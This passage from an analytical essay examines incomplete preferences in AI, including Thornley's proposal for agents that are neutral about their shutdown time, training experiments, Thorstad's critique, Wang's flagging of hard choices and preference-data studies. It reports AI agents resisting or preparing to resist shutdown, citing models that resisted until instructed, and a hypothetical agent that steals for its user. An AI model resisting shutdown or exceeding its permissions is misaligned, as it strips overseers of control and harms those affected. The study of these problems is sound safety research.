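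Ordinary reasons might also explain why people stick with their choices. After a year of music lessons, a clarinettist has skills, friends and plans that give her reason not to switch to law. The best test of Chang's view is a commitment made only a minute ago, before any of these exist. If it would not be a mistake to change one's mind then, the commitment hasn't created much of a reason.

### Thornley's proposal for shutdown

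Some researchers want to give artificial agents incomplete preferences. Theorems by Soares and colleagues and by Thornley show that agents meeting a few innocent-looking conditions often have an incentive to cause or prevent their own shutdown. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) points out that one of those conditions is completeness. Designers could therefore build an agent with no preference about when people shut it down, instead of one that ranks obedience above all other goals.

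In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. If shutdown is at noon, such an agent may prefer making five paperclips to making four, but it has no preference between any trajectory that ends at noon and any that ends at one o'clock. "Preference" here describes behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose at random.

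Thornley argues that a competent agent with no preference between different times of shutdown wouldn't resist a shutdown command, even some of the time. In the real world, no action makes the time of shutdown certain. Resisting and allowing shutdown both leave some chance of shutdown at every time, and only change the probabilities. The agent wouldn't give up anything to change those probabilities. Thornley compares it to a customer who likes five ice-cream flavours, has no preference between them, and is about to get one by the spin of a wheel. The customer wouldn't pay a dollar to bias the wheel.

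In one example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can either allow shutdown or give up one paperclip to make an early shutdown less likely.

| Action | Early shutdown: chance, paperclips | Late shutdown: chance, paperclips | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90%, 1 | 10%, 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10%, 0 | 90%, 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average number of paperclips resists shutdown. An agent that is neutral about how long it runs instead compares the actions separately for each possible shutdown time. It allows shutdown because, for both times, doing so yields one more paperclip than resisting.

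Thornley then uses a condition related to Sen's maximality, under which the agent never chooses an option if it prefers another available one, and chooses at random among the rest. Such an agent therefore never resists shutdown when some way of allowing shutdown is better for at least one length and no worse for any. He thinks this covers almost all situations, because resisting uses time, energy or computing power. An exception is when the agent builds a factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. People could guard against such accidents by having several ways to shut the agent down.

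Under some further conditions, the agent adds together the utility it expects at each length, ignoring how likely each length is. It can then make long-term investments. Suppose it can earn \$1 now, or nothing now and \$3 later if it is still running. The first plan earns \$1 at either length, which sums to \$2. The second earns \$0 at the shorter length and \$3 at the longer one, which sums to \$3, so the agent invests.

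This rule ranks every pair of options that give some chance to the same lengths. Thornley expects all real-world choices to be of this kind, so the agent's preferences would be complete in practice. That partly answers the worry that an agent might complete its preferences by itself, because the agent would already have a complete ranking of the options it will face, and that ranking would not depend on its chance of being shut down.

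The guarantee can fail when the agent can act before it learns something important. In an example that Thornley adapts from Soares and colleagues, the agent will find out whether its last period of work would earn \$3 or nothing. If it would earn \$3, people will probably shut the agent down first. Before finding out, the agent can build a robot that resists shutdown only in that case. The robot raises average earnings at the longer length from \$2.50 to \$3.33 and doesn't change them at the shorter one, so the agent builds it. Thornley replies that such preparations use resources, but this deters the agent only if the cost is large enough. If a dollar counts equally at both lengths, the agent would still build a robot that cost 40 cents.

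### Training agents to choose at random

Thornley and colleagues tested a way to train the lack of preference. A simulated agent moves around a small grid collecting coins, and it can step on a button that delays the end of the run. It repeats the same grid many times without being able to tell which repetition it is in. The reward for a coin is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the coin's value, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it chose. N is the number of times it has already chosen that length in the series, i is the number of the current run, k is the number of available lengths, and λ is 0.9. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent chose the short one in its first two runs. In the third run, collecting everything available earns a reward of 0.9 for a short run and 1.11 for a long one. The agent therefore earns more by varying its choices, and since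 it can't remember its earlier ones, it does best by choosing at random.

The researchers trained ten agents with this reward and ten with an ordinary one. The ordinary agents pressed the button almost every time. The others pressed it about half the time, and collected the most valuable coin they could reach whether or not they pressed it. They took about as long to learn to collect coins as the ordinary agents did.

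The researchers measure neutrality by the entropy of the choice between two lengths, which is 1 for an even split and 0 for a fixed choice. When they made the coin for one length up to ten times more or less valuable than the coin for the other, without correcting for this in the reward, neutrality stayed above 0.5. An agent that chooses one length 89% of the time scores 0.5, so a score above 0.5 doesn't guarantee a nearly even split.

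Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, repeated the test with neural networks on 200 grids not seen in training. Two training methods produced neutrality scores of 0.75 and 0.77. An agent choosing between two lengths would score 0.75 if it chose one of them about 79% of the time. The agents also collected 74% and 75% of the coins available at the lengths they chose, 11% and 18% better than ordinary agents. A language model that chose among five written courses of action scored 0.96 for neutrality and the maximum for collecting coins.

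Random choice is weak evidence of a lack of preference here, as it was for the manager who tossed a coin between A and C. The reward is highest when the lengths vary, so it could also produce an agent that prefers variety and might give something up to get it later. Safety depends on whether the agents refuse to give anything up to change the probability of shutdown. Thornley and colleagues left that test for future work. It would use buttons that delay shutdown only some of the time.

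### The cost of neutrality

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this training makes agents much less useful. Suppose a short run offers one coin, and pressing a button lengthens the run and makes 100 available. A neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent gets 100. The neutral agent still gets a perfect score for usefulness, because the measure compares its result only with the best possible one for the run length it chose. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected number of coins would be closer to what people mean by usefulness, but maximising it would require a preference for longer runs.

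Thorstad compares the agent's reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes. Whether or not you go to jail, you will be richer if you haven't paid, so you shouldn't pay. The argument fails because not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley had considered a similar objection about a driver who won't pay for protection against a smashed windscreen. He answers that the driver makes a mistake because they would rather pay and have an intact windscreen than not pay and have a smashed one. A neutral agent has no corresponding preference for a longer run, so it isn't making a mistake by its own standards.

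That answer defends the agent's rationality but doesn't show that the agent is useful to people who care how long it runs. In Thornley's own example, an agent that cares only about its user's bank balance can earn \$1 honestly or steal \$2. Stealing raises the chance of an early shutdown from 1% to 99%, and if the agent avoids early shutdown, it earns another \$100. Honest work is therefore worth \$100 on average and theft only \$3. But theft yields a dollar more whether or not the agent is shut down early, so the neutral agent steals. Thornley replies that people can then shut it down and retrain it to dislike stealing. This works only if they notice the theft and can undo the harm.

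The coin example is less damaging for agents in the real world if Thornley is right that they never choose between run lengths known with certainty. They would then follow a definite rule instead of pressing the button at random. But under that rule they would still give no weight to staying in operation, which is a loss whenever a longer run would do more good.

Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without this training. Thorstad argues that Thornley's theorem leaves out what an agent learns from a shutdown request. An agent that cares about people may take the request as a sign that carrying on would be harmful, and so prefer to stop. He also cites tests by Rajamanoharan and Nanda in which three leading models stopped resisting once their instructions explained how to allow the shutdown. These points weaken the case for accepting a large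 loss now, but they assume that the agent cares what people want. Thornley and colleagues intend neutrality as a backup for agents that have learned the wrong goals.

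## How AI systems handle options that cannot be ranked

Thornley wants to train agents to lack certain preferences. Wang is concerned with the opposite problem, that AI agents rank options people can't rank and that nothing in the agents marks these choices as different from the rest. He calls this the identification problem.

An agent with several objectives usually relies on a weighted sum, which ranks every pair of options, or on a Pareto method, which cannot distinguish options that can't be ranked from those that are equal or clearly ranked. Wang adds that no later step recovers this distinction. Using a weighted sum to choose from the Pareto set ranks every pair again, and if a person chooses instead, that person has to notice that the choice is hard.

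A small lead isn't a reliable sign of a hard choice either. At w = 0.5, a route scoring (9.1, 1) leads A by only 0.05, but it is better at every weight above zero. At w = 0.6, A leads C by 1.6, but the two are unranked if all weights from 0.4 to 0.6 are permissible.

Wang's conclusion that no agent that is an optimiser by design can identify a hard choice holds for agents with one fixed ranking, but not for optimisers in general. A program can solve the same problem once for each of several weights and check whether the best option changes. The network by Ambadkar and colleagues, which takes the weights as an input, could do this without new training. Each run is ordinary optimisation, and Wang's own remedy works in much the same way. Optimisers without a single fixed ranking need a set of permissible weights and a rule for what to do when the best option changes.

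Wang accepts that the argument doesn't apply directly to language models. If someone asks a model whether to visit Lisbon or Barcelona, it can reply that the choice is hard and explain why. He thinks the model is only playing the part of a decision-maker, since it predicts text and isn't planning a holiday itself. But some language models now act as agents and could book the flight. The traveller has more reason to care whether such an agent asks before booking than whether it is really weighing the two cities.

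### Wang's remedy

Wang suggests giving an agent several reward models that differ slightly in their weights. He bases the idea on a comparison by Hájek and Rabinowicz, who liken a person's permissible orderings to the members of a jury. The agent would work as follows:

1. Engineers choose several sets of weights, all of them permissible.
2. Each reward model scores the options with its own weights.
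3. If every model ranks one option higher, the agent prefers it. If every model scores the options equally, the agent is indifferent.
4. If the models disagree, the agent flags the choice as hard.

The table shows the result for models with weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on speed. A+ is again the slightly faster version of A, with scores of (9.5, 1).

| Pair | w = 0.4 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
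| A and B | A | A | A | prefers A |
| A and C | C | tie | A | flag |
| A+ and A | A+ | A+ | A+ | prefers A+ |
| A+ and C | C | A+ | A+ | flag |

The small improvement from A to A+ doesn't remove the flag, as one would expect if A and C are unranked.

For weighted sums with two objectives, two models are enough to detect a hard choice if they use the lowest and highest permissible values of w. The difference between two routes' scores is linear in w, so a route that scores higher at both ends of the range also scores higher everywhere in between. Models that use only values inside the range can miss a hard choice. Suppose the engineers use only 0.45 and 0.55, and the vehicle compares C with a faster route scoring (11, 1). The faster route scores higher in both models, by 5.5 to 5.4 and by 6.5 to 4.6. But at 0.4, which is also permissible, C scores higher, by 5.8 to 5.

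The remedy can prevent the vehicle from treating equally good routes as equal. With two objectives and two models that weight them differently, routes tie in both models only if they score the same on both objectives. But some trade-offs have an exact rate, such as paying a toll in coins or by card, and engineers should use the same rate for these in every model.

Wang presents the idea as a philosophical proposal and doesn't test it. He expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single reward model. The proposal also takes the range of weights as given, so if the engineers narrowed the range to 0.55–0.6, the vehicle would prefer A to C and would not report any difficulty in choosing.

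### Disagreement from ignorance

Engineers might also give a vehicle several reward models because they don't know the correct weight. They might believe that a single correct weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and include three guesses. This vehicle would give the same scores and raise the same flags as one whose engineers consider all three weights permissible.

Wang is aware of the similarity and compares his proposal with robust optimisation, a family of methods for making decisions that hold up when some of the numbers are uncertain. Robust optimisation assumes there is a correct set of weights, while his proposal assumes there isn't. He also says that robust optimisation uses a continuous range of weights and his proposal uses a set of separate ones, but this difference matters little if the ends of the range settle every comparison.

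Further interviews with the manager should narrow the range only if there is a correct weight to find. Engineers could represent both ignorance and permissible weights by assigning probabilities to different permissible ranges. Suppose they are 80% confident that the range is 0.4 to 0.6 and 20% confident that it is 0.55 to 0.6. The vehicle should then be 80% confident that A and C are unranked and 20% confident that A is better. The engineers have to supply the distinction between ignorance and permissible weights, because it isn't in the scores.

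### Goodman and Chang

Goodman (2021) argues in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* that AI can't resolve hard choices and that the reward hypothesis fails for them. He accepts Ruth Chang's view that the options in a hard choice are on a par, which means that a rational person's choices don't always fit a utility function. But machine learning needs an objective function that reduces every result to one number.

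Goodman applies this to proposals by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a machine learns what people value by watching their choices. Goodman thinks people partly create their preferences by choosing, so there may be no reward function to learn before they choose. He cites research in which people's preferences changed depending on whether they chose between options or priced them. Such results show that preferences can be unstable, but preferences might also be unstable when the options do have a ranking.

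Goodman's main example is fairness in hiring. Suppose software gives each candidate a score of 0.8 or 0.2 for the chance of being good at the job:

- Of 20 women, 10 score 0.8, and 8 of these are good. The other 10 score 0.2, and 2 of them are good.
- Of 20 men, 5 score 0.8, and 4 of these are good. The other 15 score 0.2, and 3 of them are good.

The scores are accurate for both sexes, but the good women average 0.68 and the good men only 0.54, which seems unfair to the men. Goodman cites a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that conditions like these generally conflict. He concludes that some definitions of fairness are on a par and that people must commit to one before they build it into a system. He calls delegating that commitment to AI "not only impossible" but "unconscionable".

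The proof shows that the employer can't satisfy every condition, but it doesn't show that the conditions are on a par, since accurate scores might matter more for this job. Goodman's practical advice is still sensible, because a definition of fairness isn't necessarily right just because software applies it.

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang wants designers to build machines that recognise hard choices, then stop and wait for a person. She calls this "the parity model of AI", according to The Dartmouth's *Oxford professor Ruth Chang discusses AI and human values* (2024). A machine could judge one option better than, worse than or as good as another, or give a fourth output that passes the decision to a person. She warns in an interview with Cherwell, *Ruth Chang* (2026), that AI's current course will definitely lead to misalignment.

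She would involve a person when options are on a par because she thinks that relation never permits you to choose by tossing a coin. She thinks the relation between the options always permits a coin toss if you are uncertain, if the options are incomparable, or if a vague word leaves the answer open. She would therefore want a machine to distinguish parity from these other cases, which Wang's flag doesn't do.

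Wang agrees with Goodman and Chang that current AI misses hard choices but criticises their arguments. Neither says enough about which kinds of AI they mean, and neither discusses advanced language models, though Goodman wrote before ChatGPT. They define hard choices in terms of a person's reasons, but Wang thinks no current AI responds to reasons at all. A self-driving car may always choose arriving late over a 50% chance of killing a pedestrian, but he thinks this is only because its algorithm ranks the options that way. He also says they offer no constructive proposal. This is a little unfair to Chang, who proposes that the machine stop and ask, although she would still need a way to detect when it should.

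### Whether a machine needs to find choices hard

Wang's most important criticism is that Goodman and Chang don't explain why a machine should recognise hard choices. Ordinary software has made decisions for people for decades without recognising them, and few people have complained. Wang thinks the problem is more pressing for AI agents because their tasks are more general and they are less supervised.

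He also argues that people would have reason to distrust an agent that never found a choice hard. If Sartre's student had decided at once between his mother and the Free French, we might think something was wrong with him. This is weak evidence about machines, because we would react that way only because we expect a son to care about his mother. We don't expect a route planner to agonise, and one that did might be no better at choosing routes.

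A single fixed weight may be enough for many purposes. If a range of weights is permissible, a vehicle that always uses one weight from that range never makes an impermissible choice. At w = 0.51 it takes A, which is no worse than C. Its choices are also consistent over time, so it avoids the series of swaps that ends with a worse route than it started with.

The vehicle's owners still don't learn that C was just as defensible, so they never get to decide whether the whole fleet should take the risky road. Detecting a hard choice is therefore useful mainly when someone would act differently after hearing about it. An engineer could get much of this benefit by checking the permissible range once, before the vehicles leave the depot.

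### Forced choices in preference data

Failing to recognise hard choices can also distort what a machine learns about people. Developers often train language models by showing people two answers and asking which is better. They use these judgments to train a reward model, which predicts what people prefer, and then train the language model to score well on it. Benavoli and colleagues argue that people who must choose between answers they can't rank will appear irrational. They may choose one answer today and the other tomorrow, and the learning algorithm will treat the reversal as a mistake.

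For example, suppose a manager who can't rank A and C settles each comparison with whatever weight between 0.4 and 0.6 comes to mind. If all these weights are equally likely, the manager chooses A over C half the time, A+ over C about 58% of the time, and A+ over A every time.

A common kind of learner gives each option one score and treats reversals as random noise. It gives A and C equal scores because the manager takes each equally often. It therefore predicts that the manager will take A+ over A only as often as over C, about 58% of the time, but the manager never takes A over A+. No set of scores fits all three results. If the training data include only the comparisons with C, they won't reveal the problem. A system that maximises the learned score will then always take A+ over C, although the manager took C in 42% of cases.

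A person's apparent mistakes can also make a robot less willing to ask her for help. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, a robot can carry out a new plan, keep the current one, or let the person decide. Suppose the robot is certain that the new plan is worth 6 to her and the current one 5, and thinks she picks the better plan 80% of the time. Asking her is worth 5.8 on average, so the robot does better by carrying out the new plan without asking. If the new plan is instead equally likely to be worth 9 or 1, acting alone is worth 5 on average and asking is worth 6.2.

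In one model of a robot that can leave decisions to a person, the robot has no reason to avoid asking her if she never makes mistakes. If she does make mistakes, it asks only when it is uncertain what she wants, and sometimes not even then. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that kept only a single best estimate of her preferences never left the decision to her. A person who can't rank two plans makes no mistake by picking either, but if she picks one and later the other, a robot that counts the switch as an error may stop asking her. The model doesn't show that today's chatbots reason this way.

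Benavoli and colleagues also describe a learner that lets people keep both options. It assumes that a person has several hidden utility functions and drops an option only if another is better on all of them. In a simulation with two utilities, the learner recovered both from 100 such choices, apart from changes of scale that leave the order the same. For the delivery routes, the two utilities could be the weighted sums at 0.4 and 0.6. The manager would then drop B and keep A and C. The learned utilities could serve as the reward models in Wang's remedy, so engineers wouldn't have to guess the range of weights.

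People may also keep both options because they have one utility function but can't detect small differences in it, which Benavoli and colleagues call limited discernibility. Suppose the manager values A and C at 5 and A+ at 5.25, and can't detect differences smaller than 1. The manager would then keep both A+ and C, just like someone who finds them incomparable. Comparing A+ with A can help distinguish the two explanations, because this manager would keep both of these too. But choosing A+ over A wouldn't rule out limited discernibility, since someone may easily see that A+ is the faster of two otherwise identical routes and still be bad at judging speed against safety.

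Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* that human preference datasets rarely include an option to prefer neither answer, since that choice seems to convey no useful information. Their own method lets language models choose neither, but counts every such reply as indifference.

Wang considers adding separate replies for "equal" and "incommensurable" but doubts this would work on a large scale, because most people don't know the distinction and a few experts wouldn't represent the public. A follow-up question might avoid the problem. If an annotator prefers neither answer, the researchers could correct a small error in one and ask again. An annotator who then prefers the corrected answer had considered the two equal. One who still prefers neither may find them incommensurable or may just be unsure.

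### Language models under conflicting principles

Buyl and colleagues studied what people and language models do when principles conflict. They used two public sets of paired answers, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, for which people had chosen the better answer in each pair. They took 21 principles from an earlier project, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and asked GPT-4o which answer followed each principle better. This sorted the pairs into three groups:

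- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours an answer, and none favours the other. For someone who needs an ambulance, "911" beats "You should call the emergency telephone number".
- **Conflict:** some principles favour one answer and some the other. "Take an aspirin" may be more helpful, while "See a doctor" does more to refer the user to experts.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either answer.

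Between 15% and 20% of pairs fell into the conflict group. For these, Buyl and colleagues calculated each principle's priority from how often it was on the winning side, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses. No principle always won, but human annotators on the Anthropic data gave high priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and low priority to helpfulness, obedience and free speech.

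The table shows how often each annotator went against a consensus and the share of pairs of principles it ranked in the opposite order from people. Each cell gives the percentage for the Anthropic data, then for the PKU data.

| Annotator | Against the consensus | Opposite order from people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 28.9 / 14.4 | – |
| Llama-3 8B reward model | 21.8 / 13.6 | 14.3 / 15.9 |
| Llama-3 8B before preference training | 66.1 / 48.2 | 69.0 / 51.3 |
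| Llama-3 8B after preference training | 67.3 / 50.3 | 71.2 / 51.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6 / 7.7 | 52.8 / 16.1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.7 / 0.9 | 35.1 / 25.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3 / 6.9 | 36.6 / 22.2 |

The reward model learned people's priorities fairly well, but using it to train Llama-3 didn't bring the language model's priorities any closer to theirs. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern. This is further evidence that a trained system may not adopt the trade-offs in its reward. However, the researchers asked the language models to judge pairs of answers, and a small model may be worse at judging answers than at writing them. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for newer ones.

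GPT-4o's low score in the first column means little, because GPT-4o's own judgments also determined the consensus. Buyl and colleagues describe decisions against a consensus as arbitrary, and *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) suggests that annotators misread or ignored the principles. Both descriptions are too harsh on the human annotators, who hadn't received these 21 principles. Anthropic had largely let its annotators follow their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, and the annotators may have cared about something that wasn't on the list.

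The conflicts also don't show that the answers were unranked. Wang points out that a conflict between principles is essentially the same as two options both being Pareto-optimal, and he makes a similar criticism of other studies of how language models handle dilemmas. The fact that no principle always won isn't evidence of unranked answers either. A vehicle with a fixed weight of 0.5 favors speed when it chooses A over B and safety when it chooses C over B, even though it follows the same exact rule both times.

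### What reversals would show

Buyl and colleagues' measures combine results from many different pairs, so they don't show whether a model would reverse its choice if given the same pair twice. Researchers could test this by repeating each pair with the answers in the opposite order and in slightly different words. If a model's choices vary even when the format stays the same, they could improve one answer slightly and see whether the choices become consistent.

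A model might choose like the manager who tossed a coin between A and C, and between A+ and C, but always took A+ over A. It might do so because it has no ranking of A and C, because it applies a slightly different weight each time, or because it imitates people who found the choice hard. Wang concludes that behaviour alone can't distinguish unranked options from equal or uncertain ones, because the difference depends on reflection about values.

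He is right about the options but less clearly right about the agent. On Thornley's definition, a model that chooses at random lacks a preference, whatever the cause. But we can't tell from its behaviour whether a careful person should find A and C unranked. A model trained to toss a coin between preventing a genocide and eating a piece of cake would lack a preference in Thornley's sense, even though preventing the genocide is clearly better.

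### Deferring, randomising or revising

Once an agent has flagged a choice as hard, Wang sees three possible responses. It can defer to a person, pick at random, or change its own objectives until it has a preference.

Deferring to a human works well when choices are rare and can wait, as with the rules for allocating livers, but badly for a self-driving car, which might have to hand control to its passenger in the middle of a junction. According to Tech Policy Press' *Should we leave it to AI to make our hard choices*, whether to delegate a decision depends on the structure of the choice and the values involved, not on how much is at stake. The stakes seem to matter too, though. A choice between Lisbon and Barcelona may have the same structure as a choice between two medical treatments, but only the medical choice is clearly worth interrupting someone for.

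A manager can also decide in advance how the vehicle should handle flagged choices, for example by having it take the safer route. If the permissible weights run from 0.4 to 0.6, the vehicle then takes a faster but less safe route only if that route scores higher at every permissible weight, which it does whenever it scores higher at 0.4, the weight least favourable to speed. The vehicle therefore makes the same choices as one with a single weight of 0.4, apart from ties. The extra reward models no longer affect which route it takes, although they can still be used to record which choices were hard.

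Picking at random is fast, takes little computation, and spreads the vehicles between A and C. Wang considers it fine for choosing a holiday but often inappropriate for weightier decisions. Chang objects to it in every hard choice, but only as a response to how the options compare. She treats outside considerations such as saving time separately, so her view seems to allow a coin toss when a vehicle has one second to decide. The vehicle also has to store the result, because tossing a new coin at every offer could lead it into the same losing series of swaps.

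Wang adds that randomising partly releases an agent from accountability, because the choice no longer depends on the agent's internal state. This matters only if AI agents can be accountable, which he says most philosophers doubt. The people who programmed the coin toss are still responsible for using one. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that it is sometimes good if nobody is fully responsible for what a machine does. If so, returning a painful choice to a person isn't always an improvement.

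The third response is what Wang means by resolving a hard choice. If Sartre's student decides to fight after long reflection, he has changed what he cares about and now has a preference. Wang thinks no current AI can do this. Some programs modify their own rewards, but only within limits and for purposes that people have chosen. Programmers could easily make a vehicle narrow its range of weights whenever it meets a hard choice, but Wang wouldn't count this as deliberation. He doesn't give a test for telling the two apart in a machine.

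Even the simple version shows why letting the vehicle narrow its own weights would be risky. Suppose it settles one choice between A and C by narrowing its weights to between 0.55 and 0.6, so that it prefers A. It will then also prefer a route scoring (7, 2) to one scoring (3, 6), a choice it would previously have flagged. A choice made on one delivery has therefore made the vehicle favour speed on later trips, in places its engineers may never have considered. Wang leaves open whether the benefits could outweigh such risks. The case for allowing it is weak at present, since a vehicle can propose a new range and let a person approve it before the next trip.
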